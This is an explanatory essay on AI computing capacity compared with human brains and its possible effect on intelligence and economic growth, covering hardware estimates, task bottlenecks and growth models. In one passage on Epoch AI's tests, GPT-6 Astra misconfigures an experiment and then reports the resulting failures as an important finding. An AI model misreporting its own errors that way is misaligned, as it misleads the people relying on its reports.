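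At 500 words per second each, the million copies would produce nearly 60 trillion tokens a day, as much as 240 million people think in a working day. Based on GPT-5's token use, that output would equal the work of 7 to 72 million people. Dean's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then looks reasonable, even slightly low. The AI's abilities are much more speculative. But the division of hardware shows why a company might run far fewer AI workers than it could, since AI researchers, like human ones, need computing power for their experiments.

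### How many would anyone want?

All these counts start from the hardware. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, starts from demand as well as hardware. Shiller counts "digital minds", AI systems that people might think deserve moral consideration because they have enough traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and flexible intelligence. Unlike a count of digital workers, this includes virtual friends and game characters, and excludes a tool that writes excellent code but has no personality or goals of its own.

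To estimate demand, Shiller guesses how many customers each possible use might have and how quickly they would adopt it, then adds up the results. The median is 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. Most of these are virtual friends, assistants and similar companions. The mean is far higher, at 2.5 billion in 2035, because in some unlikely scenarios companies run enormous numbers of AI employees, researchers or simulated people.

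The supply estimate multiplies the world's future AI computing power by the share that goes to digital minds, and divides by what one of them needs. In the moderate scenario for 2030:

(6.16 × 10^23 FLOP/s × 0.01%) ÷ (1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s) = 44 million

The last figure is what Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, uses to process 100 tokens per second. If each mind instead requires 10^15 FLOP/s, an estimate for the human brain, the same hardware supports only about 62,000 minds. Shiller also gives a figure of 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the much larger Llama 3 405B, which is close to the brain estimate. At two operations per weight and 100 tokens per second, the figure should be 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a tenth as much.

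Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit, and this remains fairly well supported even at the higher figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per mind. The median forecast for 2035 is 253 million minds, which would use about 3.4 percent of the computing power in the moderate scenario if they all ran at once. Most wouldn't, since Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week.

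The reasoning is strongest for companions, because people have limited free time, and weaker for work. Shiller recognises that research, planning and similar uses have no obvious limit, and a firm that profits from a thousand AI researchers may want a million. If each AI researcher needed as much computation as a brain, 8 billion of them would need more hardware than exists in Shiller's moderate scenario for 2035.

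### Is hardware or demand the limit?

In 2026, hardware seems to be the tighter limit, at least for the best models. Emberson and Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's chips could generate if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They modelled the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, and corrected their calculations with results from 111 real tests. These chips could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with short requests, but only around 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, as in long agent sessions. The lower rate amounts to 43 trillion tokens a day, enough for 5 to 54 million digital workers if each used tokens at GPT-5's rate on software tasks.

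To estimate demand, the two researchers looked at the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. At GPT-5's rate of token use, that equals between an eighth of a digital worker and slightly more than one per employee. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as people at these two companies, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

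Measured this way, demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, demand would overtake supply in early 2027, but the ranges are so wide that this could already have happened. The estimate of demand growth is also doubtful, because the token totals mix large models with small ones and include the text that agents reread. Supply for agents has since grown faster, increasing 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 by Li's later measure.

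Revenue and spending on computing are growing at more similar rates. Li and Bye estimate that leading developers' revenue has recently grown fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If revenue kept growing fivefold, annual revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, revenue would be between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion. Unless demand for AI were two to five times what the revenue trend implies, some of the chips would have no paying customers.

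But Stewart also reports David Roodman and Luke Emberson's finding that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter for three years. If that continued for five more quarters, the cost would be about a twenty-fourth of today's, and the same work would bring in only $110 to $220 billion. Developers can earn more than that only if customers buy far more work or move to better and more expensive models, as they have so far.

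Employers have good reason to use AI for every task it can do reliably. The 2025 study estimated that a debugging task that takes an engineer an hour costs $50 to $100 in wages and $1 to $10 with GPT-5. How many tasks AI can do reliably is less certain. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own research work, and none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

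There can therefore be a shortage of the most capable agents and a glut of cheap ones at the same time. Emberson and Sevilla expect that if hardware runs short, the largest models will go to uses that justify a high price, such as coding, and other users will move to smaller models. Hardware would then limit the number of the most capable agents, perhaps to tens of millions, while the number of cheap ones would depend on how much work people can find for them.

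## Would more computation than all people mean more intelligence than all people?

Ants have more neurons than people do. In 2022, Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that about 20 quadrillion (2 × 10^16) ants live on Earth. If each ant has 250,000 neurons, the totals are:

ants: (2 × 10^16) × (2.5 × 10^5) = 5 × 10^21 neurons

people: (8.2 × 10^9) × (8.6 × 10^10) ≈ 7 × 10^20 neurons

Ants therefore have about seven times as many neurons as humanity. The number of ants and the number of neurons per ant are both rough estimates. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, explain that Schultheiss's team gathered counts from more than 26,800 square metres of leaf litter and scaled them up to whole habitats. The number of neurons per ant is a guess based on other insects. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito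 brains*, counted about 199,000 in a fruit fly and 218,000 to 226,000 in three species of mosquito. Most insect brains have between 100,000 and 1 million cells, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, which would give ants 3 to 28 times humanity's total. Ant neurons probably have fewer synapses than human ones, so counting synapses instead would bring the totals closer together.

Whatever the exact ratio, ants are not collectively more intelligent than people. Another quadrillion ants would form more colonies, not a cleverer colony.

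### What turns computing power into ability

How much a computer achieves with each operation depends on its algorithm. Suppose a program has to find one name in an alphabetical list of a billion. If it checks the names one after another, it needs 500 million comparisons on average. If it checks the middle name, discards the half of the list that can't contain the name it wants, and repeats, it needs about 30. A computer using the slow method would have to be about 17 million times as fast to finish as quickly.

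A language model also has to be trained. Before training, its weights are random numbers and it produces gibberish, though it performs as many operations per token as it will afterwards. Training needs data, either examples to imitate or tasks with answers that somebody can check. Developers have far more of both for programming than for running a company.

When many copies of a model work together, the results also depend on how they are organised. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The agents tended to overrate their own work, so the testers added a second agent to inspect each result as a demanding client would and send it back for changes. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the center reports that this improved the results and helped the agents make good use of a larger budget.

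### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Extra hardware doesn't help achieve all three equally.

*Speed superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Pablo, explains that Bostrom used the term for a system with the abilities of an ordinary person that thinks far more quickly. Adding chips speeds up a language model only up to a point, because the model writes its tokens in order and each one depends on those before it. Chips that serve fewer users at once also answer each of them faster, but write much less in total. Anthropic charges twice as much for a fast mode of its Claude Fable 5.2 model, which writes up to 2.5 times as quickly.

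A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or individual across many fields. Bostrom thought it would be best at problems that divide into parts, and that its builders could improve it by adding members or organising them better. Adding chips contributes most directly to this kind of superintelligence, since twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the same model.

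*Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, uses Bostrom's definition of a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent. It could solve problems that no number of ordinary minds could solve together. Ants fall short of people mainly in quality, so adding more ants doesn't help. Developers can try to improve quality by training better models or letting a model reason for longer, but neither guarantees a particular new ability.

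Longer reasoning also makes a model slower. Fable 5.2 has the highest score on a broad index of AI ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that the model generated 275 million tokens to reach that score, almost four times the median for competing models. On average, each task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54. O'Shei concludes that such a model suits overnight jobs better than live conversation.

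The world's total computing capacity in FLOP/s is the same whether the chips run many fast copies of a weak model or a few slow copies of a strong one.

### Reasons to expect more ability from more computation

Models have improved steadily as developers have used more computation to train them. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well language models of different sizes predicted text, and found that the error fell along a smooth curve:

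prediction error ∝ (training computation)^-0.05

On this curve, ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 11 percent. The mid-2026 stock of chips would have to grow 265-fold to reach parity at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. If training runs grew in proportion, the error would fall by about 24 percent. Similar reductions separated models that could barely keep to a topic from models that could write working programs. The curve does not show which abilities will come next, or when.

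Spending more on computation can also improve the results of a model that has already been trained. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a set of 21 machine-learning tasks. In each task, an agent has 12 hours and $10, $50 or $200 for computing power and data to build a model that does a particular job. The stronger agents reliably built better models when they had more money. This finding supports the inference that more computation leads to more ability, but only for agents already good enough to spend the money well.

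AI systems can share knowledge more easily than people can. A person who learns chemistry cannot copy the knowledge into anyone else's head, so every generation spends much of its thinking on learning what others already know. A model with a billion copies needs to be trained only once, which leaves more of the copies' combined computation for new work. The copies share less once they are in use, because what one works out during a customer's project normally doesn't reach the others unless someone saves it in a form they can read or uses it for further training.

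Copies can also work much faster than people on tasks that suit them. Before releasing its model Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At eight hours a day, that is about seven and a half times as long.

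The same exercise showed the limits of speed. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but that it overestimated how new its ideas were and often cited research that was only loosely relevant.

### Reasons not to add up minds

A Roman engineer's brain performed about as many operations per second as a modern engineer's, but the modern engineer can do far more because of writing, schools, instruments and two thousand years of other people's discoveries. Humanity's abilities come largely from this accumulated knowledge and from how people divide up work, and a sum of operations per second doesn't measure either one.

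AI companies have already used a large part of that accumulated knowledge as training data. A model trained on humanity's books and papers starts with some of that knowledge, so it does not have to compete with humanity by computation alone.

Only a small fraction of humanity works on any one problem. A specialised field of mathematics may have a thousand active researchers, whose brains together have the processing capacity of a thousand H100s by Carlsmith's central estimate. AI can exceed the computation people devote to that field long before it reaches humanity's total, so matching that total is much too high a threshold for some purposes.

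**Problems that cannot be split up.** Some work has to happen in order. A rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law gives the most that extra workers can achieve:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Amdahl's law limits how much extra workers can speed up a task when some of its steps must happen in order. If those steps make up a tenth of the work, a thousand equally fast AI copies finish about 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million finish only about 10 times as fast. Time spent on coordination would make the gain smaller still. Faster copies can shorten a chain of reasoning, but they can't make a cell culture grow more quickly. The law also applies to people, so eight billion brains can't do such a task eight billion times as fast as one.

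**Copies that make the same mistakes.** Asking many people for an estimate and averaging their answers works because their errors partly cancel out. If the errors are correlated, the crowd is worth fewer independent judges:

independent judges = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

The correlation r is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when everyone makes the same error. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are only as accurate as two independent judges, and adding more copies hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.1, they are as accurate as about ten. People share errors too, because they read the same textbooks, but they differ more in training and experience than copies of one model do.

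The Center for AI Safety saw a related problem when it tried to replace its human graders with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to accept about as many projects by older models as people did, but the judge then accepted far too many by newer models. It accepted 17.9 percent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with 6.25 percent for human graders, and 18.8 percent of those by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, compared with 8.3 percent.

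One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Catching the fake required inspecting the 3D file, and the agents are weak at using 3D software, whether they are doing the work or judging it. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them.

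Mistakes shared by copies of an AI matter much less when a computer can check the answer reliably, because then only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, a thousand attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Many copies are therefore much more useful for finding a proof than for deciding on a business strategy.

**Learning from little data.** A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, or 290 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, some 50,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the model learned about far more subjects than any one person and in dozens of languages, while people also learn from sight, touch and practice. But it suggests that a model may perform poorly at skills that few people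 have written about, and adding more chips doesn't create the missing examples.

The gap has narrowed in some settings. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules players have to work out themselves. But games give immediate feedback, which is often missing in office work.

### A sceptical forecast from 2023

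In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued in detail against quickly concluding from progress in AI that it will replace human labour. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity. They entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at about 10 to 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically or strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less.

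The essay lists ten things that would have to happen and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Three of them concern the step from computing power to ability:

| Condition by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |

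Together, these conditions have a 3.8 percent probability. The other seven are that robots become cheap and capable, that chip and power production expands hugely, and that progress isn't derailed by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics or economic depression. Their combined probability is about 10 percent, which lowers the overall probability to 0.4 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. They defended the method by saying that their conditions were general enough to cover many routes to AGI and that each probability took the earlier steps into account. For example, they assumed that a world on the way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world.

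Their doubts about learning were similar to the point about data. People acquire many skills over years by acting, seeing what happens and trying again, and a collection of finished examples cannot replace that experience. A developer would need simulations or a way for many copies of the AI to practise at once.

The low probability for running costs depends partly on a high estimate of the brain's computation, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. At 10^20, one human equivalent would need 100,000 H100s. If each chip's $30,000 price is spread over four years, it costs about 86 cents an hour, or $86,000 an hour for all of them, before electricity. At Carlsmith's 10^15, one chip would be enough, at less than a dollar an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for wide error, giving an 80 percent chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much.

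Since then, AI has become useful with far less hardware than their central figure of 10^20 FLOP/s. A GB300 chip can run one or two copies of Fable 5, according to the figures behind Li and Bye's count of agents, so each copy uses at most about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1/40,000 of that figure. AI is also cheap for work it can do. The freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's test paid an average of $600, and the testers limited Fable 5 to $150 for each.

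These agents still fall short of doing nearly all valuable tasks, so we can't tell from them how much computation AGI would need. The prediction for 2043 remains open, and nothing since 2023 has settled the probabilities for war, regulation or robots. But a brain estimate of 10^20 poorly predicted how much hardware valuable intellectual work requires.

### What AI could and couldn't do in 2026

AI's most impressive results in 2026 were in mathematics. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test by Epoch AI, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also credits the model with helping to solve long-open problems. Fable was used to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. In July, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.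 The discovery is evidence of quality, since checking possibilities faster would probably not have been enough.

In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every method of solving a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described a proof that a computer had checked in the proof language Lean. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP is not equal to VNP, which settled a question, open since the late 1970s, about the difficulty of algebraic calculations.

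Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also solved two open problems in black hole physics, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 30 hours, they translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had begun a project on the same proof in 2024 with five years of funding.

AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs run the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the test includes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include architecture, animation, data analysis and product design.

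When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By mid-2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, about twice the rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the early increase came from better testing conditions, such as access to more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. Even so, an increase this large in about a year is very fast.

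In the mid-2026 results, the models' success rate also did not fall as projects took people longer, as would be expected if a shortage of thinking time were the main obstacle. The agents finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music or test a game that runs in real time.

Results were less encouraging when Epoch AI tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models realistic assignments, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work as they would an employee's. The best models in October met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

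In one assignment, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better on coding and data analysis, where the assignments were more clearly defined. Epoch AI had dropped one simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right, and staff now partly automate that step.

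Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including these two, fell short of the employee standard on every task in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two score similarly on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

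Epoch AI is one small organisation, and its standards may be higher than most employers', but other tests also show large gaps. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in high-value fields including chip design, law, finance and biology, and the best model scored 12 percent at the start of November. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but "jagged", because it falls well behind people on parts of many tasks. Mollick adds that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

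The pattern fits the arguments about checking and data. Mathematicians can verify a proof with certainty, so a developer can train a model on millions of problems and then run it many times on a new one. Nobody can check a research plan or a chart's design that way, and the standards for judging them are often unwritten and known to only a few colleagues. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the models have also improved at work that only people can judge.

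### How good is the yardstick?

AI achieved all this with hardware that, by most estimates, has far less processing capacity than all human brains combined. If chip sales stay on trend through the end of 2026, the world's stock would reach almost 50 million H100-equivalents. The table uses that figure for the world's stock and 800,000 H100-equivalents for a large training run.

| FLOP/s for one brain | World's AI chips, as a share of humanity's total | One large training run, as a share of humanity's total |
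|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 60% | 1% |
| 10^15 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 10^17 | 0.006% | 0.0001% |

AI doesn't need as much computing power as humanity to outperform every person alive on a particular problem. It solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades when all the world's AI chips together had less than 1 percent of humanity's computing power, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. Most of those chips were being used for other work.

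At the lowest estimate, 10^13, the world's AI chips equal about 5 billion brains, yet the best models could not do a research assignment to the standard that Epoch AI expects of a single employee. Epoch AI tested individual agents, so the result doesn't prove that a huge, well-organised group of them would fail. But a thousand more copies with the same poor judgement might have agreed with the first one.

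A defender of this comparison could fairly answer that estimates like Carlsmith's always assumed the right software, and that these failures only show that developers don't have it yet. But that makes humanity's total less important. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match one person, a single Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022, is already fast enough, and the remaining obstacle is software. Better software could then bring human-level work on any number of chips, before or after their combined capacity passes that of all human brains. That capacity would mainly determine how many copies could do the work at once.

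## What would it do to economic output?

Economists use a production function to estimate how much an economy makes from its workers and equipment. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, uses one in which AI workers add to human ones. If an AI worker is as productive as a person, it is:

output = capital^0.35 × (technology × (human workers + AI workers))^0.65

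Capital means buildings, machines and other equipment, and technology means how much people can make with the same inputs. The exponents add to 1, so doubling both capital and workers doubles output. Adding 1 percent more workers without more capital raises output by about 0.65 percent, because each worker has less equipment.

### If AI workers add to the workforce

Suppose 8.2 billion digital workers, one for each living person, join a human workforce of 3.6 billion:

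workforce: (3.6 + 8.2) ÷ 3.6 = 3.28 times as large

output with the same capital: 3.28^0.65 = 2.16 times as large

output once capital has also grown 3.28-fold: 3.28 times as large

Output would roughly double at first and more than triple once companies had built enough factories, vehicles and laboratories for the larger workforce. If the tripling took twenty years, it would add about 6 percentage points to annual growth.

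If each digital worker needs one H100-equivalent, the chips and data centers would cost about $410 trillion at the price of the New Carlisle site. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the first doubling would be worth about $140 trillion a year. The hardware would pay for itself in about three years, not counting running costs, which would give companies good reason to build more. Models of this kind often predict extremely fast growth because AI workers produce the income that pays for more AI workers.

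The calculation assumes that AI can do every job, but a billion extra programmers can't drive buses or look after children.

### If half of all tasks still need people

A second kind of model divides production into tasks. How much the economy gains from automating some of them depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of another. When this elasticity is below 1, every task is essential. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses but no extra nurses can treat only a limited number of additional patients.

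Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. If the amount of work done on each half starts at 1, the formula is:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ AI's half + 0.5 ÷ people's half)

With 3.28 times as much work on AI's half, output rises to 1.53 times its original level. With a hundred times as much, it rises to 1.98 times, and with an unlimited amount it exactly doubles. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job in which half the steps cannot speed up. If a house takes a month to design and a month to build, even instant designs would only let the same builders finish twice as many houses.

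The first model has no such limit, for two reasons. In the model, AI can do all the work that people do, so there are no bottleneck tasks. The elasticity between capital and labour is also 1, so a shortage of equipment slows growth but never stops it. Even if AI could do only half of all tasks, unlimited AI labour would still produce unlimited output if the elasticity between tasks were 1.

The doubling also assumes that people who used to do the automated tasks add nothing to the remaining ones. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) instead assumes that those people and their equipment move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then gets twice as many workers, so output quadruples. The table gives the most that unlimited AI labour could achieve under each assumption.

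| Share of the economy that AI automates | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01× | 1.03× | 1.02× | 1.04× |
| A third | 1.2× | 1.8× | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| Half | 1.3× | 2.7× | 2× | 4× |
| 90% | 2.7× | 27× | 10× | 100× |

Economists disagree about which elasticity to use. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from research on how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 for substitution between tasks. They point out that the two elasticities differ once companies can switch a task from people to machines. This switching makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than tasks are, so Erdil and Besiroglu's range is probably too high for this purpose. But even at 0.3, automating 90 percent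 of the economy would have very large effects if people could move to the remaining 10 percent.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent in a year, about ten times the usual rate. They mainly argue that the size of the workforce has always limited growth because workers, unlike machines, can't be manufactured. AI workers would remove that limit. A larger economy could buy more of them and fund more research, which would raise output further. New ideas get harder to find, but they calculate that growth would still accelerate if doubling both machines and AI workers, with no new ideas, raised output by at least 60 percent.

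Growth could also become explosive without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. In a simple model, the highest cost that allows growth of 30 percent a year is:

cost of one AI worker = $150,000 × (share of income saved)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, using Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for one brain. At that cost, explosive growth would require the economy to save and invest 20 percent of its income, a normal rate for a Western country. At 10^16 FLOP/s, each worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. At 10^13 FLOP/s, it would need to invest less than 1 percent. Whether the model predicts explosive growth can therefore depend on the estimate of the brain's computing power.

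The $15,000 figure was too low for 2023. It is based on an H100 speed of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is the chip's sparse eight-bit speed. At half that speed, and with the 40 percent utilisation that Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, the chips alone would cost $37,500 per worker, and the required saving rate would be 38 percent. If chips have become 30 percent more cost-effective each year since then, the rate has fallen back to about 22 percent. None of these figures includes the cost of robots.

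One objection is that more workers don't automatically raise living standards. When a country's population doubles, it can double its output by making more of the same things for more people. AI workers don't buy houses or haircuts, so people already alive would have to want all the extra output. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this objection, but answer that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would take many times today's output but no new inventions.

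They also judged that regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments would have so much to gain from allowing AI. Overall, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### GATE

Epoch AI later built a more detailed model called GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes how it connects computing power to growth:

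1. Investment buys chips and pays for research that improves both chips and software.
2. Developers use some of the computing power to train models. Models trained with more of it can do more kinds of tasks.
3. The rest runs digital workers, who work with people, equipment and natural resources to produce output.
4. Part of the output pays for more AI, and the cycle repeats.

Economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent a year, depending on the assumptions. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the standard settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

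GATE includes bottleneck tasks. Its standard elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. At that elasticity, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that automating 30 percent of tasks would raise output at most about 2.5-fold, a limit that an economy growing at 20 percent a year would reach in five years. Growth can therefore be very fast for a while despite bottlenecks, but it can continue past that limit only if AI learns to do more tasks.

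Potlogea and Ho also tried less favourable assumptions, in which investors were uncertain about how much AI could automate, developers ignored some of the wider benefits of their research, and workers could not change tasks. With all three assumptions, growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century.

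GATE's near-term predictions are not believable. The standard settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. They also give an ideal investment in AI of $25 trillion for 2025, while actual spending on AI chips and data centers was below $1 trillion a year in 2026. Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as a sign that companies invest too little. It could equally mean that investors know about obstacles the model leaves out.

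*GATE* (2025), the model's technical paper, lists several such obstacles. The model leaves out the supply of training data and assumes that a single planner makes every investment decision, with no competing companies. It also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and that it can replace people in physical work without robots. However, the model leaves out anything AI might contribute to research in other fields, which lowers its estimate of output.

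### RAND's simulations to 2045

Sytsma used the production function from the start of this section to simulate an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In one version, AI is only a tool that helps human researchers. In the other, AI agents can do any job, including research, and companies can create more of them by buying computing power. Sytsma ran each version 1,000 times with different assumptions.

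| Scenario | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1× |
| AI as a tool | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03× |
| AI agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68× |

The report's main result is that agents add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, compared with an economy that uses AI as a tool. A few extreme simulations raise this average, and the median is 2.6 points. Over twenty years, an extra 2.6 points a year makes an economy about two-thirds larger, while in the report the economy with agents is on average 3.6 times as large.

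The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma varied this number by a factor of a thousand and called the range highly speculative, with no direct evidence behind it. In 2 percent of the simulations, agents were so inefficient and computing power so scarce that the economy grew slightly more slowly than with AI tools.

The simulations assume that agents are safe and can replace people perfectly, that companies adopt them without disruption, and that no bottleneck tasks remain. Sytsma presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits rather than a forecast. Even under these optimistic assumptions, growth is typically 4 to 6 percent, because buying the computing power takes time.

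### Why earlier inventions didn't speed up growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an article by the economist Charles Jones, points out that this period includes electricity, engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Perhaps the economy needed these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times as productive.

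Jones and Christopher Tonetti explain this with "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. They estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If companies had not automated any new tasks after 1950, productivity would have grown 87 percent less since then, even with the same improvements in machines. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks, because making machines better at the same tasks soon brings little gain.

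Jones and Tonetti estimated the shares of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT to list important tasks and judge when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". The loss would still be 57 percent with the least favourable elasticity they tried, but their results depend heavily on ChatGPT's figures. In the main estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If companies automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

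If AI did everything that software does now, perfectly and for free, output would rise by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, because software makes up 2 percent of the economy. If it did all the work that people can do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by about 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. Both gains are one-time and assume that workers don't move to other tasks. If workers can move, the second gain rises to about 78 percent.

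Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which automation also speeds up research. If machines improve at the rate they have in American business as a whole, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10 percent by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

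Even a few tasks that only people can do would limit output in the long run. If people must always do 5 percent of the work, such as running a kindergarten class or caring for a confused patient at night, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, unlimited automation of the rest would raise output 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, perhaps 0.5 percent a year.

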